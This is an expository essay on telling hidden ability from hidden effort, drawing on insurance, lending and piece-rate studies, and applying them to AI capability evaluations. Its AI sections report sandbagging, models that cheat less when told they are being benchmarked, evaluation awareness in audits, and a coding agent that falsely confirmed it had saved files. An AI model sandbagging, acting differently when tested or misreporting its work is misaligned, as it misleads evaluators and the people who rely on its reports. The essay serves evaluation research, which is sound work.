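# Separating hidden effort from hidden type in evaluating AI agents

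## Why one score cannot separate ability from effort

An agent that does badly at a task may be unable to do better, or it may not be trying. Economists have spent decades telling these two explanations apart, mostly with records from insurance, credit and labour markets, where people often know which is true but have reasons to hide it. The same problem now arises in testing AI models. Developers and outside testers judge how dangerous a model is partly by what it fails to do, and a failure is much weaker evidence of safety if the model could have succeeded.

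The agent here is whoever or whatever does the task: a driver, a borrower, an employee, a language model. The evaluator is the party that sees the results and has to draw conclusions from them. A simple way to write down the relation is

y = f(ability, effort) + noise

where y is the result, f is the rule that turns ability and effort into an expected result, and noise is luck. The evaluator sees y and wants to know what lies behind it.

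### Hidden type and hidden effort

In car insurance, some drivers are riskier than others because of their eyesight or temper. A lasting trait like this, which the evaluator cannot see, is a hidden type. How carefully someone drives on a particular evening is hidden effort, a choice that burdens the agent and affects the result, but that the evaluator cannot see. If an insurer finds that customers with full cover have more accidents than customers with minimal cover, it cannot tell why from its claims table, because two explanations would produce the same table. Perhaps people who know they are accident-prone buy more insurance. Economists call this adverse selection, where agents of different hidden types choose different contracts. Or perhaps full cover makes people careless because the insurer will pay for the damage. This would be moral hazard, where the terms an agent faces change its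 hidden effort.

Lenders face the same problem. If defaults rise after a bank raises its interest rate, the bank may have driven away sound businesses and kept shaky ones that never much expected to repay in full. Or it may have kept the same borrowers but left them so little of their own profit that they stopped working hard. Similarly, when a firm switches from hourly pay to piece rates, output may rise because fast workers joined and slow ones left, or because the existing staff sped up.

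*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies these ideas to AI systems in which one model assigns subtasks to others. It illustrates hidden effort with a gold mine. A miner who works hard strikes gold with probability 2/3, and one who shirks does so with probability 1/3. A strike is worth $2,000 to the employer and a miss is worth $500. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks. The employer, knowing this, pays as little as possible (zero, in a model where the miner has no other work available) and expects to make $1,000. A bonus of $100 for each strike makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

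The employer in this story never sees the digging but knows both probabilities in advance, and relies heavily on that knowledge. Without it, a record of one strike in three attempts could come from a good miner who shirks or from a poor one who digs all day. Most evaluators know neither the type nor the effort.

### Two agents who both score 0.6

Suppose an agent's expected score is its ability multiplied by its effort, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Agent A has ability 0.6 and effort 1, so its expected score is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Agent B has ability 0.9 and effort 2/3, so its expected score is also 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

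Repeating the test gives a more precise score but doesn't help an evaluator tell A from B. Suppose each run is a separate task that the agent either passes or fails. The standard error of the average score is about 0.05 after 100 runs and about 0.005 after 10,000, so the evaluator becomes very sure that the score is 0.6. But A is exactly as likely as B to produce any given sequence of passes and fails, so no statistic computed from the sequence can favour one over the other. An evaluator who starts out 95% confident that the agent is like A will still be 95% confident after a million runs.

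This is a failure of identification. A question is identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, could answer it. A larger sample would measure the score more precisely, but even a perfectly known score would fit every combination of ability and effort whose product is 0.6.

Effort cannot exceed 1, so ability must be at least 0.6, assuming the agent did not raise its score by guessing or cheating. A test score therefore gives a lower bound on ability, but not the upper bound that people usually want for safety purposes.

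To get further, the evaluator has to change the conditions. Say she raises the stakes, so that a high score now earns the agent something it wants. A is already trying fully and stays at 0.6. B raises its effort from 2/3 to 5/6 and scores 0.75. If ability stayed fixed between the two tests, the ratio of the scores equals the ratio of the efforts:

y₂ / y₁ = effort₂ / effort₁ = 0.75 / 0.6 = 1.25

B's effort went up by a quarter. Since the new effort is at most 1, the old effort was at most 0.8, and B's ability is at least 0.75. The evaluator now knows that B was holding back and has a higher lower bound on its ability, but she still doesn't know that the true figure is 0.9. To find that, she would need conditions under which B tries fully, and some reason to believe that it did.

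The inference leans on two assumptions, and either can fail. The change has to move effort, and it has to leave ability alone.

| Change in conditions | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Higher stakes, and B responds | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Higher stakes, and B does not care | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New instructions with a hint that only A needed | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In the third case, the evaluator sees no change and may wrongly conclude that B is doing its best. In the fourth, the hint raises A's ability from 0.6 to 0.7, and if the evaluator mistakes the new instructions for a pure incentive, she will wrongly accuse A of slacking. So a rise in the score is good evidence of withheld effort only if the new instructions could not have helped an agent that was already trying. The absence of a rise is even weaker evidence of full effort, unless there is independent reason to think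 the agent cared about the stakes.

### Testing what an AI model can do

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks, such as fixing a bug or planning a chemical synthesis, that a tester gives an AI model to find out what it can do. The tester scores the answers and reports a result such as the share of tasks solved. Capability is the best performance the model can reach on a task with its current weights (the numbers set by training) and the tools it has been given. It is the model's counterpart to ability and is part of its hidden type, along with any preferences it has.

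A tester records a model's performance, which can fall short of its capability for ordinary reasons, such as a vague prompt, a missing tool or too little time. Elicitation means closing that gap through better prompts, better tools or further training. A model can also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its capability on an evaluation. Researchers have produced sandbagging in experiments, for instance in models that did worse on tests where a high score would have counted against their deployment. Elicitation that assumes the model is trying may fix the ordinary problems without fixing sandbagging.

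Ability is hard to measure even without sandbagging. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the nonprofit tester METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' abilities that could speed up AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

Evaluation awareness is one reason to worry about effort in particular. A model that recognises, or behaves as if it recognises, that it is being tested could try harder than it does elsewhere, or less hard. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that the AI developer Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal states went through transcripts of automated behaviour audits. In 43% of them, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let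 this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in direction or in size. The objection is fair, because knowing how often a model notices a test is of limited use to an evaluator who doesn't know what the model then does differently. More audits of the same sort would make the 43% figure more precise but would not measure the change in behaviour.

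In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When one extra line at the start told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The line gives no help with the task, so a change in Fable 5.2's ability is unlikely to explain the drop. An evaluator who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the line, or only without it, would have had a single score and no sign that it depended on that line. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measured only cheating, so whether models hold back capability in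 the same conditional way needs separate tests.

### What a low score licenses

If a model scores low because it can't do better, the developer can train it further if the skill is useful, and nobody needs to act yet if the skill is dangerous. If it scores low because it withheld effort, more training on the skill doesn't address the cause, and a low score on a dangerous skill is falsely reassuring. Economists also use different remedies for the two problems. Rauba and colleagues write that better monitoring and rewards tied to results address hidden actions, while stronger screening addresses agents that misrepresent their type.

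Developers rely on low scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remains well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and its effect on the pace of research is in line with current trends. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, reasoned similarly in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It judged the company's own evidence inadequate to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but accepted the conclusion because other evidence suggested that the model was incapable of such work in key domains.

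Limited capability is also part of the argument that a model poses little risk from misalignment, meaning that its aims differ from those its developer intended. In its September system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and refers to its August *Risk Report* (2026). The first claim in that report's misalignment argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who work only from a document largely have to accept the company's measurements of capability.

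The argument's first reassurance that misaligned models won't do great harm is that they probably can't do much in secret. This is partly circular, because a misaligned model might have a motive to look less capable than it is. The measurements fully support the reassurance only if the models were trying when tested, and whether they were is part of what is in dispute. The first limitation Anthropic lists in its own document is that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

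The loop is probably not fatal. Holding back consistently across many tests without leaving traces takes considerable skill, and a model of modest ability might well be bad at it. Reviewers also have evidence from outside the tests. For Opus 4.6, METR pointed to the lack of public reports of the model automating any key domain. If sandbagging explained this lack of reports, the model would also have had to underperform for its ordinary users, many of whom were pushing it as hard as they could.

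Still, models are getting closer to the thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A score that understates a model's capability by a third may not change the verdict if the model is far below a threshold, but it could reverse the verdict if the model is close.

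### Strategy and error outside the laboratory

One way to try to settle the matter is to watch models in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in screenshots and shared chat logs that users posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. A first automatic filter kept 183,420 of about 3.4 million posts. A stronger language model then scored each of these from 0 to 9, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more.

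Strategy is hard to tell from ordinary error, so the scoring model was instructed to default to "mundane error" whenever it was in doubt, and a post whose behaviour might be a mere mistake could not reach 5. Of the 698 incidents counted, 516 scored exactly 5, which means that a strategic reading is more plausible than a mundane one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. The rule is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it also means that a model that disguised its strategy as incompetence would tend to be left out of the count.

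One incident in the collection closely resembles the 0.6 example. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, told its user that it had saved files to disk when it had only kept them in its working memory. The user asked it twice to check, the model confirmed that the job was done, and the data was later lost. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this under strategic deception, and they may be right, but a model that had lost track of what it had done could have produced the same transcript.

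The researchers found no sandbagging, which they attribute to the concept applying only to tests, so it should not appear in ordinary use. Their result therefore provides little evidence about how often models underperform when someone is measuring them. Each transcript also records a model under a single set of conditions, and the researchers could not rerun the episode with different stakes, as they could in a laboratory test.

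## What a link between contract and outcome can show

For each customer, an insurer records which contract she chose, what the company knew about her when she signed, and whether she later reported an accident. Most evaluators lack such records. Adverse selection and moral hazard both predict that customers with more cover will have more accidents than similar customers with less. Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, turned that prediction into a simple test, which economists call the positive correlation test.

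### How the test works

The researcher fits two equations to the same customers. Chiappori and Salanié (2002), in *Testing Contract Theory*, a survey of the field, write them roughly as follows:

full cover = 1 if Xβ + ε > 0, and 0 otherwise

accident = 1 if Xγ + η > 0, and 0 otherwise

X stands for everything the insurer sees, such as the driver's age and type of car, and β and γ are weights that the researcher estimates. The leftover term ε stands for everything else that affects whether a customer buys full cover, and η for everything else that affects whether she has an accident. The researcher then tests whether ε and η are correlated. A positive correlation means that people who bought more cover than expected, given X, also tended to have more accidents than expected.

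Researchers testing for hidden information need to control for what the insurer observes about each customer. Suppose that owners of powerful cars crash more often and also prefer full cover, and that the insurer already charges them for the extra risk. A researcher who cannot see engine size will find a link between cover and accidents, even though nobody hid anything from the insurer. Chiappori (1999), in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, stresses that the predicted link holds only among customers who look identical to the insurer, since customers can choose a contract but not their risk class.

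Even the right control variables aren't always enough, because the result can depend on how their effects are modelled. Cohen and Siegelman's survey of several dozen studies, *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2010), reports that Puelz and Snow found a link in 1994 among 3,280 customers of an American car insurer. Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse later repeated the analysis on data from Quebec and found no link once they allowed the control variables to have non-linear effects.

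Drivers also don't claim for every accident. A driver with full cover may claim for hitting a gatepost, while a driver with minimum cover pays for the repair himself and the insurer never hears of it. This can create a link between cover and claims even when both drivers have the same number of accidents, so most researchers count only accidents that involve several vehicles or injuries.

French law requires drivers to insure against damage to others, and they can pay extra to cover their own cars. Chiappori and Salanié compared 1989 data on drivers who had only the compulsory cover with data on drivers who had anything more. Cohen and Siegelman list the sample as 20,716 drivers who were insured by 21 companies and got their licences between 1986 and 1988, though elsewhere they put the group at about 6,000. Beginners are a fairly uniform group, which makes simple equations safer to use. They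 also have little driving history, which helps because insurers price experienced drivers partly on past accidents, and a researcher who leaves this history out will overstate how much the insurer doesn't know.

Chiappori and Salanié first fitted the two equations separately and looked for a correlation between the residuals, then fitted them jointly and estimated the correlation. They also grouped drivers with the same profile and checked within each group whether cover and accidents were independent, which avoids assuming any particular equation. None of these tests could reject a correlation of zero.

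### Two worlds, one table

Suppose the test had found a link. Imagine an insurer with 10,000 customers who look identical on paper, half with full cover and half with minimum cover.

In a "sorting" world, 5,000 of the drivers are risky and have a 15% chance of an accident each year whatever their contract. The other 5,000 are safe and have a 5% chance. All the drivers know which kind they are, so the risky ones buy full cover and the safe ones do not.

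In a "careless" world, all 10,000 drivers are alike. With minimum cover they drive carefully and have a 5% chance of an accident, and with full cover they drive less carefully and have a 15% chance. Half of them have full cover for a reason unrelated to their driving, perhaps because the nearest branch sells nothing else.

| | Sorting world | Careless world |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents among the 5,000 with full cover | 750 | 750 |
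| Accidents among the 5,000 with minimum cover | 250 | 250 |
| Total if everyone had minimum cover | 1,000 | 500 |

The insurer's records contain only the first two rows, which are the same in both worlds. The insurer would need to know the last row before changing its contracts.

The gap between the two groups has two parts. Write R(full buyers, minimum) for the accident rate that the buyers of full cover would have if they held minimum cover instead, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

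gap = [R(full buyers, full) − R(full buyers, minimum)] + [R(full buyers, minimum) − R(minimum buyers, minimum)]

The first bracket is the effect of full cover on the people who bought it, and the second is how much they would differ from the other customers if both groups had the same cover. The brackets are 0 and 10 percentage points in the sorting world, and 10 and 0 in the careless world. The insurer never observes R(full buyers, minimum), which appears in both brackets. The table would look the same if it were 15%, 5% or anything in between. Chiappori describes the two stories as very close except for an "inverted causality", in which either risk leads to the contract or the contract leads to risk.

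Patients with more generous health insurance spend more on care, and the reason matters for policy. Chiappori and Salanié note that if generous cover makes people use more care, making them pay part of the bill will curb the excess. But if people who need more care choose the generous plans, limiting cover takes insurance away from people who want it and saves nothing.

### Why a correlation of zero proves less than it seems

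The French result could mean that drivers had no hidden information and that cover did not change how they drove, or it could mean that the two brackets cancelled each other out.

Suppose cautious drivers have a 5% chance of an accident with minimum cover and 10% with full cover, while bold drivers have a 10% chance with minimum cover and 15% with full cover. The cautious drivers worry, so they buy full cover, and the bold drivers buy the minimum. Both groups then have accidents at a rate of 10%, and the correlation between cover and accidents is zero. Yet full cover has doubled the accident rate of the drivers who bought it, and the two groups differ in hidden type. These two effects cancel in the formula, (10 − 5) + (5 − 10) = 0.

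Economists call this pattern, in which lower-risk people buy more insurance, advantageous selection. It can hide adverse selection as well as moral hazard. Cohen and Siegelman's best example is a 2006 study by Finkelstein and McGarry of American long-term care insurance. Elderly people's own estimates of their chance of entering a nursing home predicted whether they later did, even after allowing for the insurer's prediction. People with higher estimates were also more likely to be insured, so they had private information and acted on it. But the insured as a group were no more likely to need care than the uninsured. Finkelstein and McGarry attribute this to a second kind of buyer, cautious and at relatively low risk, who offset the buyers with higher estimates.

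Traits other than caution could also do this. Fang, Keane and Silverman found that older Americans with Medigap, a private supplement to the public Medicare programme, had medical spending about $4,000 a year lower than those without it. But among people in similar health, spending was about $2,000 higher for those with Medigap. Their preferred explanation is that people with greater cognitive ability both look after their health better and are more likely to buy the supplement.

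It is still unclear how much advantageous selection can explain. Cohen and Siegelman cite theoretical work by De Donder and Hindriks, who argue that it cannot produce a negative link between cover and risk when precautions cost only money. There is better evidence that cautious people buy more insurance than that this is enough to offset all the other effects.

A correlation of zero can also arise because customers don't know their own risk, don't act on what they know, or predict accidents less well than the insurer. Cohen's study of an Israeli car insurer suggests the first explanation. She had all the information the insurer had, and found no correlation among drivers with less than three years' experience. Among new customers with more experience, those who chose the low deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) made 36% more claims on average than those who chose the standard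 one. After controls, their chance of at least one claim large enough to qualify under either contract was still about 4% higher.

This is a problem for the French test, because the beginners who make it statistically clean are also the drivers least likely to know how risky they are. But that doesn't fully explain the French result, because a driver can become careless once she has full cover without knowing her own risk. Strong moral hazard should therefore show up among beginners too, unless something offset it. Experienced French drivers may also differ from Israeli ones. French insurers share claims records, whereas at the time an Israeli driver with a bad record could escape it by switching companies, and Cohen found that such drivers were more likely to switch.

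### The pattern across markets

Some economists have called the evidence on the correlation mixed. Cohen and Siegelman disagree, because they see no reason to expect the same result in every market, or even for every group of customers within a market.

| Market | Are people with more cover riskier? | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | Sometimes | No for French beginners, yes for experienced Israeli drivers |
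| Annuities | Yes | Death rates of men who chose to buy one were about two-thirds of the general rate in the US and UK |
| Life insurance | Mostly no | Policyholders in the US and UK die at lower rates than the population |
| Long-term care | No | The insured are no more likely to need care |
| Health insurance | Mostly yes | The heaviest users tend to choose the more generous plans |
| Crop insurance | Mostly yes | High-risk corn farmers in Iowa bought more cover |

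An annuity pays an income until death, so the customers who cost the insurer most are those who live long, while for life insurance they are those who die early. If people simply acted on private knowledge of how long they would live, both markets should show adverse selection. Wealth may explain why they don't both do so. Richer people live longer and buy more of both products, which strengthens the link between coverage and cost to the insurer for annuities and weakens it for life insurance.

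A later paper by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, *Asymmetric information in insurance*, extends the prediction to more general markets and reports a positive correlation in a French dataset. The result can also depend on how cover is measured. In Danish car insurance, Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen, in *The Importance of the Choice of Test for Finding Evidence*, found a significant correlation when they measured cover relative to the premium, but not when they measured it in money. The choice of sample matters too, because a survey of current policyholders misses some of the highest-risk buyers, those who died soon after buying a policy. A study by He, which followed Americans from the time they bought life insurance, found that buyers were 19% more likely to die over the next 12 years than people who did not buy it.

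### A reform in Finland

To divide the gap between hidden effort and hidden type, a researcher needs some evidence of how the same people behave under other terms. *Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection in the Social Insurance Market for Entrepreneurs* (Benzarti, Harju and colleagues, 2026) combines the correlation test with a reform that comes close to providing this. In Finland, business owners pay contributions that determine their pension, sick pay and parental benefits. Before 2011, owners of more than half of a firm could choose how much income to insure, while those with smaller stakes had to insure their full wages. The reform lowered the threshold to 30%, so owners with stakes between 30% and 50% could now choose.

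They cut the share of their income that they insured by about 13 percentage points relative to other owners, or 16% of its earlier level. If cover encourages people to claim, their claims should then have fallen too. Benzarti and colleagues compared the change in their claims with the change among owners of 50% to 70% of their firms, who had been free to choose their cover throughout. This comparison removes lasting differences between the groups, provided that their risks would otherwise have moved in parallel. Fewer than 3% of owners crossed either ownership threshold, and that share did not jump around the reform, so few seem to have changed their stakes to get the terms they wanted.

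Total days of sick and parental leave claimed rose by only 0.15 a year relative to the comparison group (standard error 0.28), from an average of 2 days. Benzarti and colleagues conclude that moral hazard is near zero.

They tested for adverse selection by checking whether owners raise their cover before an event they can foresee. Expectant parents, for example, have time to do so, because parental benefits depend on insured income in the preceding 12 months. Among owners who went on to claim, cover stayed roughly flat in the years before retirement, parental leave and sick leave. This is good evidence that few people raise their cover shortly before claiming, but weaker evidence against selection on lasting traits, since someone who has always expected poor health could have chosen high cover years earlier and kept it.

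The correlation test can pick up such lasting differences, and it did find a link. Insuring 120% of income instead of 20% was associated with retiring 0.59 years earlier, a predicted life 0.79 years longer and 1.13 more days of sick leave a year. Earlier retirement and longer life together mean drawing the pension for 1.38 more years. Each year of contributions raises the annual pension by 1.5% of insured income, so for an owner insuring €54,462, the longer payout costs 0.015 × €54,462 × 1.38 ≈ €1,127 per year of contributions, or about 10 cents for each extra euro contributed. Sick leave adds about 1 cent per extra euro and parental leave about 0.6 cents.

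The reform helps test where this link comes from, but the result for sick leave is less precise than "near zero" suggests. If moral hazard explained the whole correlation, insuring 13 percentage points less of one's income should cut sick leave by about 0.13 × 1.13 ≈ 0.15 days a year. The estimated fall was 0.24 days with a standard error of 0.22, which is compatible with both 0.15 and zero. A larger reform of the same kind could give an estimate precise enough to separate the explanations.

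The result also doesn't show what would happen if some owners could drop out altogether, because every owner kept at least minimum cover. In a survey, only a small share of owners said they knew very well which benefits they were entitled to. People can't respond much to terms they don't know, so this group's weak response to contract terms is poor evidence about how well-informed owners would behave.

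### Comparing agents on different terms

The insurer's problem arises whenever an evaluator compares agents who face different terms. A tester might compare two AI models after telling only one of them that a high score will restrict its use. If that model scores lower, it may have tried less hard because of the warning, or it may be the weaker model. Controlling for visible differences helps, but the traits in question are ones the evaluator can't see. She needs to observe the same agents under other terms, preferably ones they did not choose, and random assignment is the cleanest way to arrange that.

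## Changing the terms after people have chosen them

In the insurance example, the missing number was the accident rate that buyers of full cover would have had with minimum cover. An experimenter can measure such a rate by letting people choose a contract and then, without warning, giving some of them a different one. The new terms can affect how those people behave afterwards but not their choice, which they made based on the original terms.

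Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, tried this with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% annual interest on small loans without collateral. The median loan was 1,000 rand (about $150), roughly a third of a typical borrower's gross monthly income, and most loans ran for four months. Around 15% of repeat borrowers defaulted, and first-time borrowers defaulted twice as often.

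### Three interest rates for one client

Between July and October 2003, the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter showed an offer rate, which the lender had drawn at random within the client's risk category. The rate could be from 3.25% a month to the client's usual rate, which was 11.75% for most clients.

In response, 5,028 clients (8.7%) went to a branch and applied. Loan officers assessed them as if they would pay the usual rate and approved 4,348. Each approved client then chose a loan size and length before the lender's software revealed the contract rate, the rate they would actually pay. It was lower than the rate in the letter in 41% of cases. In the rest it was the same, and the officer didn't mention that it could have been lower.

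Once the paperwork was complete, the branch manager told a randomly chosen 47% of borrowers that if they stayed in good standing, they would keep their contract rate on all new loans for a year. This reward was worth having because the discount averaged 3.5 percentage points a month and more than half of the lender's borrowers usually borrowed again within a year.

Why should any of this affect repayment? In Karlan and Zinman's model, a borrower takes a loan of 1 and puts it to some use that succeeds with probability p and then returns Y. Her hidden risk and her effort together determine p. If r is the contract rate and C is what defaulting costs her, her expected payoff is

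p × (Y − 1 − r) − (1 − p) × C − effort

A lower contract rate leaves the borrower more money when things go well. The reward raises C, because a defaulter loses the cheap future loans. Either change gives her more reason to make an effort. Karlan and Zinman could not observe why people failed to repay, so "effort" here covers anything a borrower does that affects repayment, which might include working extra hours or cutting back on other spending.

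### Splitting a gap of six points

Suppose there are only two rates, high and low, and the lender finds these default rates (the numbers are invented).

| Rate in the letter | Rate in the contract | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 20% |
| High | Low | 16% |
| Low | Low | 14% |

A lender that never surprised anyone with new terms would see only the 20% and the 14%, and could not tell how much of the 6-point gap was due to effort.

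The groups with default rates of 20% and 16% had both accepted the same high offer, and chance decided which borrowers got a cheaper contract. The two groups should therefore contain the same mix of people, so the 4-point difference between them measures effort. The 2-point difference between the groups with default rates of 16% and 14% measures selection, because both had the same cheap contract but had responded to different letters.

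20 − 14 = (20 − 16) + (16 − 14) = 4 + 2

This is the formula from the insurance example, but the surprise rate cut lets the lender observe the middle term, which the insurer never sees. The lender also needs that term for its pricing. It should expect 16% of borrowers to default if it cuts the rate only for people who have already accepted a high one, and 14% if it advertises the low rate.

The reward allows another test of effort. If two borrowers saw the same offer and signed the same contract, but only one heard about the reward, they differ only in what they stand to lose by defaulting.

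The split of 4 and 2 depends partly on which groups of borrowers can be compared. The real lender only lowered rates, so nobody accepted a low offer and then got an expensive contract. Suppose some borrowers had, and 17% of them defaulted. The expensive contract would then have added only 3 points to their default rate (17 − 14), and selection among people with expensive contracts would also have been 3 points (20 − 17), so the same gap of 6 would split evenly. The two splits differ in this way when people who accept high rates also respond more strongly to them. That can be a sign of selection on moral hazard, where people choose a contract because of how much they expect to change their behaviour under it.

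### Checking that the surprise was a surprise

The comparison fails if clients know their contract rate before they apply. Some clients with low contract rates would then have applied only because of the low rate, so the effort comparison would no longer be between the same kinds of people.

Karlan and Zinman could check for this, because clients who had heard they were due a discount should have been more likely to apply. Clients with low contract rates were no more likely to apply than others, and loan officers were no more likely to approve them. No client turned down the loan after being approved. A lower rate might also have led borrowers to take bigger loans, which would have been harder to repay, but only about 3% of those who got a lower rate changed the amount.

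A lender probably couldn't do this every year. Clients would learn to expect a discount at the branch, and the rate in the letter would stop determining who applied.

### What 13% to 21% means

Karlan and Zinman measured default in three ways. On average, borrowers were behind on 9% of what they owed and spent 22% of months in arrears, and 12% of accounts ended up in collection. The reward lowered these figures by 1.9, 2.8 and 2.5 percentage points. Dividing each reduction by its average gives 21%, 13% and 21%, hence the estimate that moral hazard explains perhaps 13% to 21% of default.

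Karlan and Zinman call the estimate rough. It measures how much default fell in response to one particular reward. Each extra percentage point off the future rate cut default by about another 4%, so a more generous reward might well have prevented more. The estimate is therefore evidence that at least some default depended on effort, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how much.

The immediate discount had a much weaker effect than the promise of future ones. Borrowers whose contract rate was one point lower spent about 3% fewer months in arrears, a difference that was only marginally significant, and the other measures showed no clear effect. A researcher who had varied only the contract rate might have wrongly concluded that these borrowers were already doing all they could, when the promise of future discounts led them to do more.

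The evidence for selection is weak, but selection may not have been small. Higher offer rates were associated with more default in every specification, though never at a statistically significant level. The share of debt past due rose by an estimated 0.5 percentage points for each additional point on the monthly offer rate, with a standard error of 0.3. By that estimate, the share would be about 4 points higher at an offer of 11.75% than at 3.25%, compared with an average share of 9%. The experiment was not precise enough to distinguish an effect of this size from zero.

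Selection was probably also harder to find because the clients had all borrowed before and repaid well, so the lender already knew a good deal about them. The lender also tried writing to strangers, but 3,000 letters to people on a purchased mailing list produced one borrower, and another 5,000 letters produced two responses.

### Effort that people already expected to withhold

As Karlan and Zinman state, the selection part has a more basic limit because it combines unobserved risk with effort that borrowers expected, when they applied, to make or withhold.

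Suppose two people accept a loan at a high rate. One has an unreliable income and may be unable to repay however hard she tries. The other has a steady income but knows that she tends to neglect her debts. A high rate deters them less than it would a reliable borrower, because they are less likely to pay it in full. Both are more likely to default than people who would accept only a low rate, even after the lender gives everyone the same contract. The experiment counts both as selection, even though the second is withholding effort and most people would call only the first a higher risk.

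The surprise therefore isolates the effort that changes with the terms. Effort that someone withholds under both sets of terms looks like part of her type. Karlan and Zinman found moral hazard, so their design does not measure selection on risk alone.

The two kinds of selection can also cancel out, as two kinds of buyer do in long-term care insurance. If high rates attracted people with riskier incomes who also planned to try unusually hard, the offer rate might have no visible effect on default.

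### Taking a bonus away

A later experiment with another South African lender avoids part of this problem by removing one group's incentive to make an effort. In *Referrals*, Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) studied a scheme in which existing clients could earn a bonus by recommending a friend for a loan. The bonus was 100 rand (about $12) for most of the study. The lender promised some clients the bonus if the friend's loan was approved, and others only if the friend repaid on time. A client promised the bonus for repayment can improve her chances of earning it by choosing a reliable friend and by later pressing that friend to repay.

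After approving each friend's loan, the lender phoned the client who had made the referral. It told half of the clients whose bonus depended on repayment that they would get their 100 rand straight away, whether or not the friend repaid. It told half of those with the approval bonus that they could earn another 100 rand if the friend repaid. It reminded the rest of their existing terms, so that the phone call itself could not explain any difference.

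| | Client chose a friend expecting a bonus for approval | Client chose a friend expecting a bonus for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| After the call, no money depends on repayment | No reason to pick a reliable friend or to press one | Reason to pick a reliable friend, but not to press |
| After the call, money depends on repayment | Reason to press, but not to pick carefully | Reason to do both |

In the model, the friend repays with probability θ + σe, where θ is how likely she is to repay without pressure, e is the pressure the client applies, and σ is how much each unit of pressure raises her probability of repaying. If no money depends on repayment, the client has no reason to press, so e is zero and she repays with probability θ. Comparing the two groups in the top row of the table therefore shows whether clients who expected a repayment bonus had picked friends with a higher θ.

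The same comparison in the bottom row would be harder to interpret. Clients expecting a repayment bonus might have picked friends who were easy to pressure, so a difference in repayment could come from σ as well as θ. Bryan and colleagues point out that earlier designs, including the one with the three interest rates, have to assume that a person's type is unrelated to how strongly she responds to incentives. Removing the bonus makes this assumption unnecessary, but it only removes pressure from the client, so θ still includes a friend's own willingness to make an effort.

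A bonus worth about 3% of the average loan cut default from around 20% to around 10%. The lender saved far more than it paid out, and it kept offering the bonus after the experiment ended.

Bryan and colleagues found no evidence that clients picked friends who were more likely to repay. Clients seem to have tried to, because those expecting a repayment bonus recommended fewer relatives and more friends. Perhaps clients knew nothing useful that the lender's own checks had missed. But the experiment was small. The lender handed out 4,408 referral cards, clients' friends brought back 430, and 245 of those friends got loans. That is about 60 loans for each cell of the table if the cells were equal in size. At a default rate of 15%, the standard error of the difference between two such cells is about 6.5 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points.

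### The same workers before and after

Employers change pay more often than lenders run experiments, and researchers can sometimes follow the same workers through the change. The best-known case is Safelite, an American company that replaces car windows. During 1994 and 1995, it moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate of about $20 per window. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44%.

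A working paper of the same title, Lazear (1996), shows how to split the gain. It uses monthly records for about 3,700 installers and regresses the logarithm of windows installed per day on whether the worker was on piece rates that month, controlling for season and year. The estimated effect of piece rates is 0.36, or about 43% more windows per day. The regression compares everyone on hourly pay with everyone on piece rates, so the estimate includes the effect of any change in who worked there.

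Lazear then gives each worker a separate baseline, which means that the estimate comes only from people whom the company employed under both systems. The effect drops to 0.20, or about 22%. Effects measured in logarithms add up, so

0.36 = 0.20 + 0.16

and about five ninths of the gain came from the same people installing more windows. The rest reflects a different mix of people. The piece rate made the job more attractive to fast workers, and the company's records fit this, because the link between low output and leaving became stronger after the change.

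The same method gives a different answer for sick leave. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60% after the change, but nearly all of the drop came from turnover, as people who took little sick leave replaced people who took a lot. The effect almost vanished when Lazear compared the same workers before and after the change, so little of it came from people making more effort to come to work.

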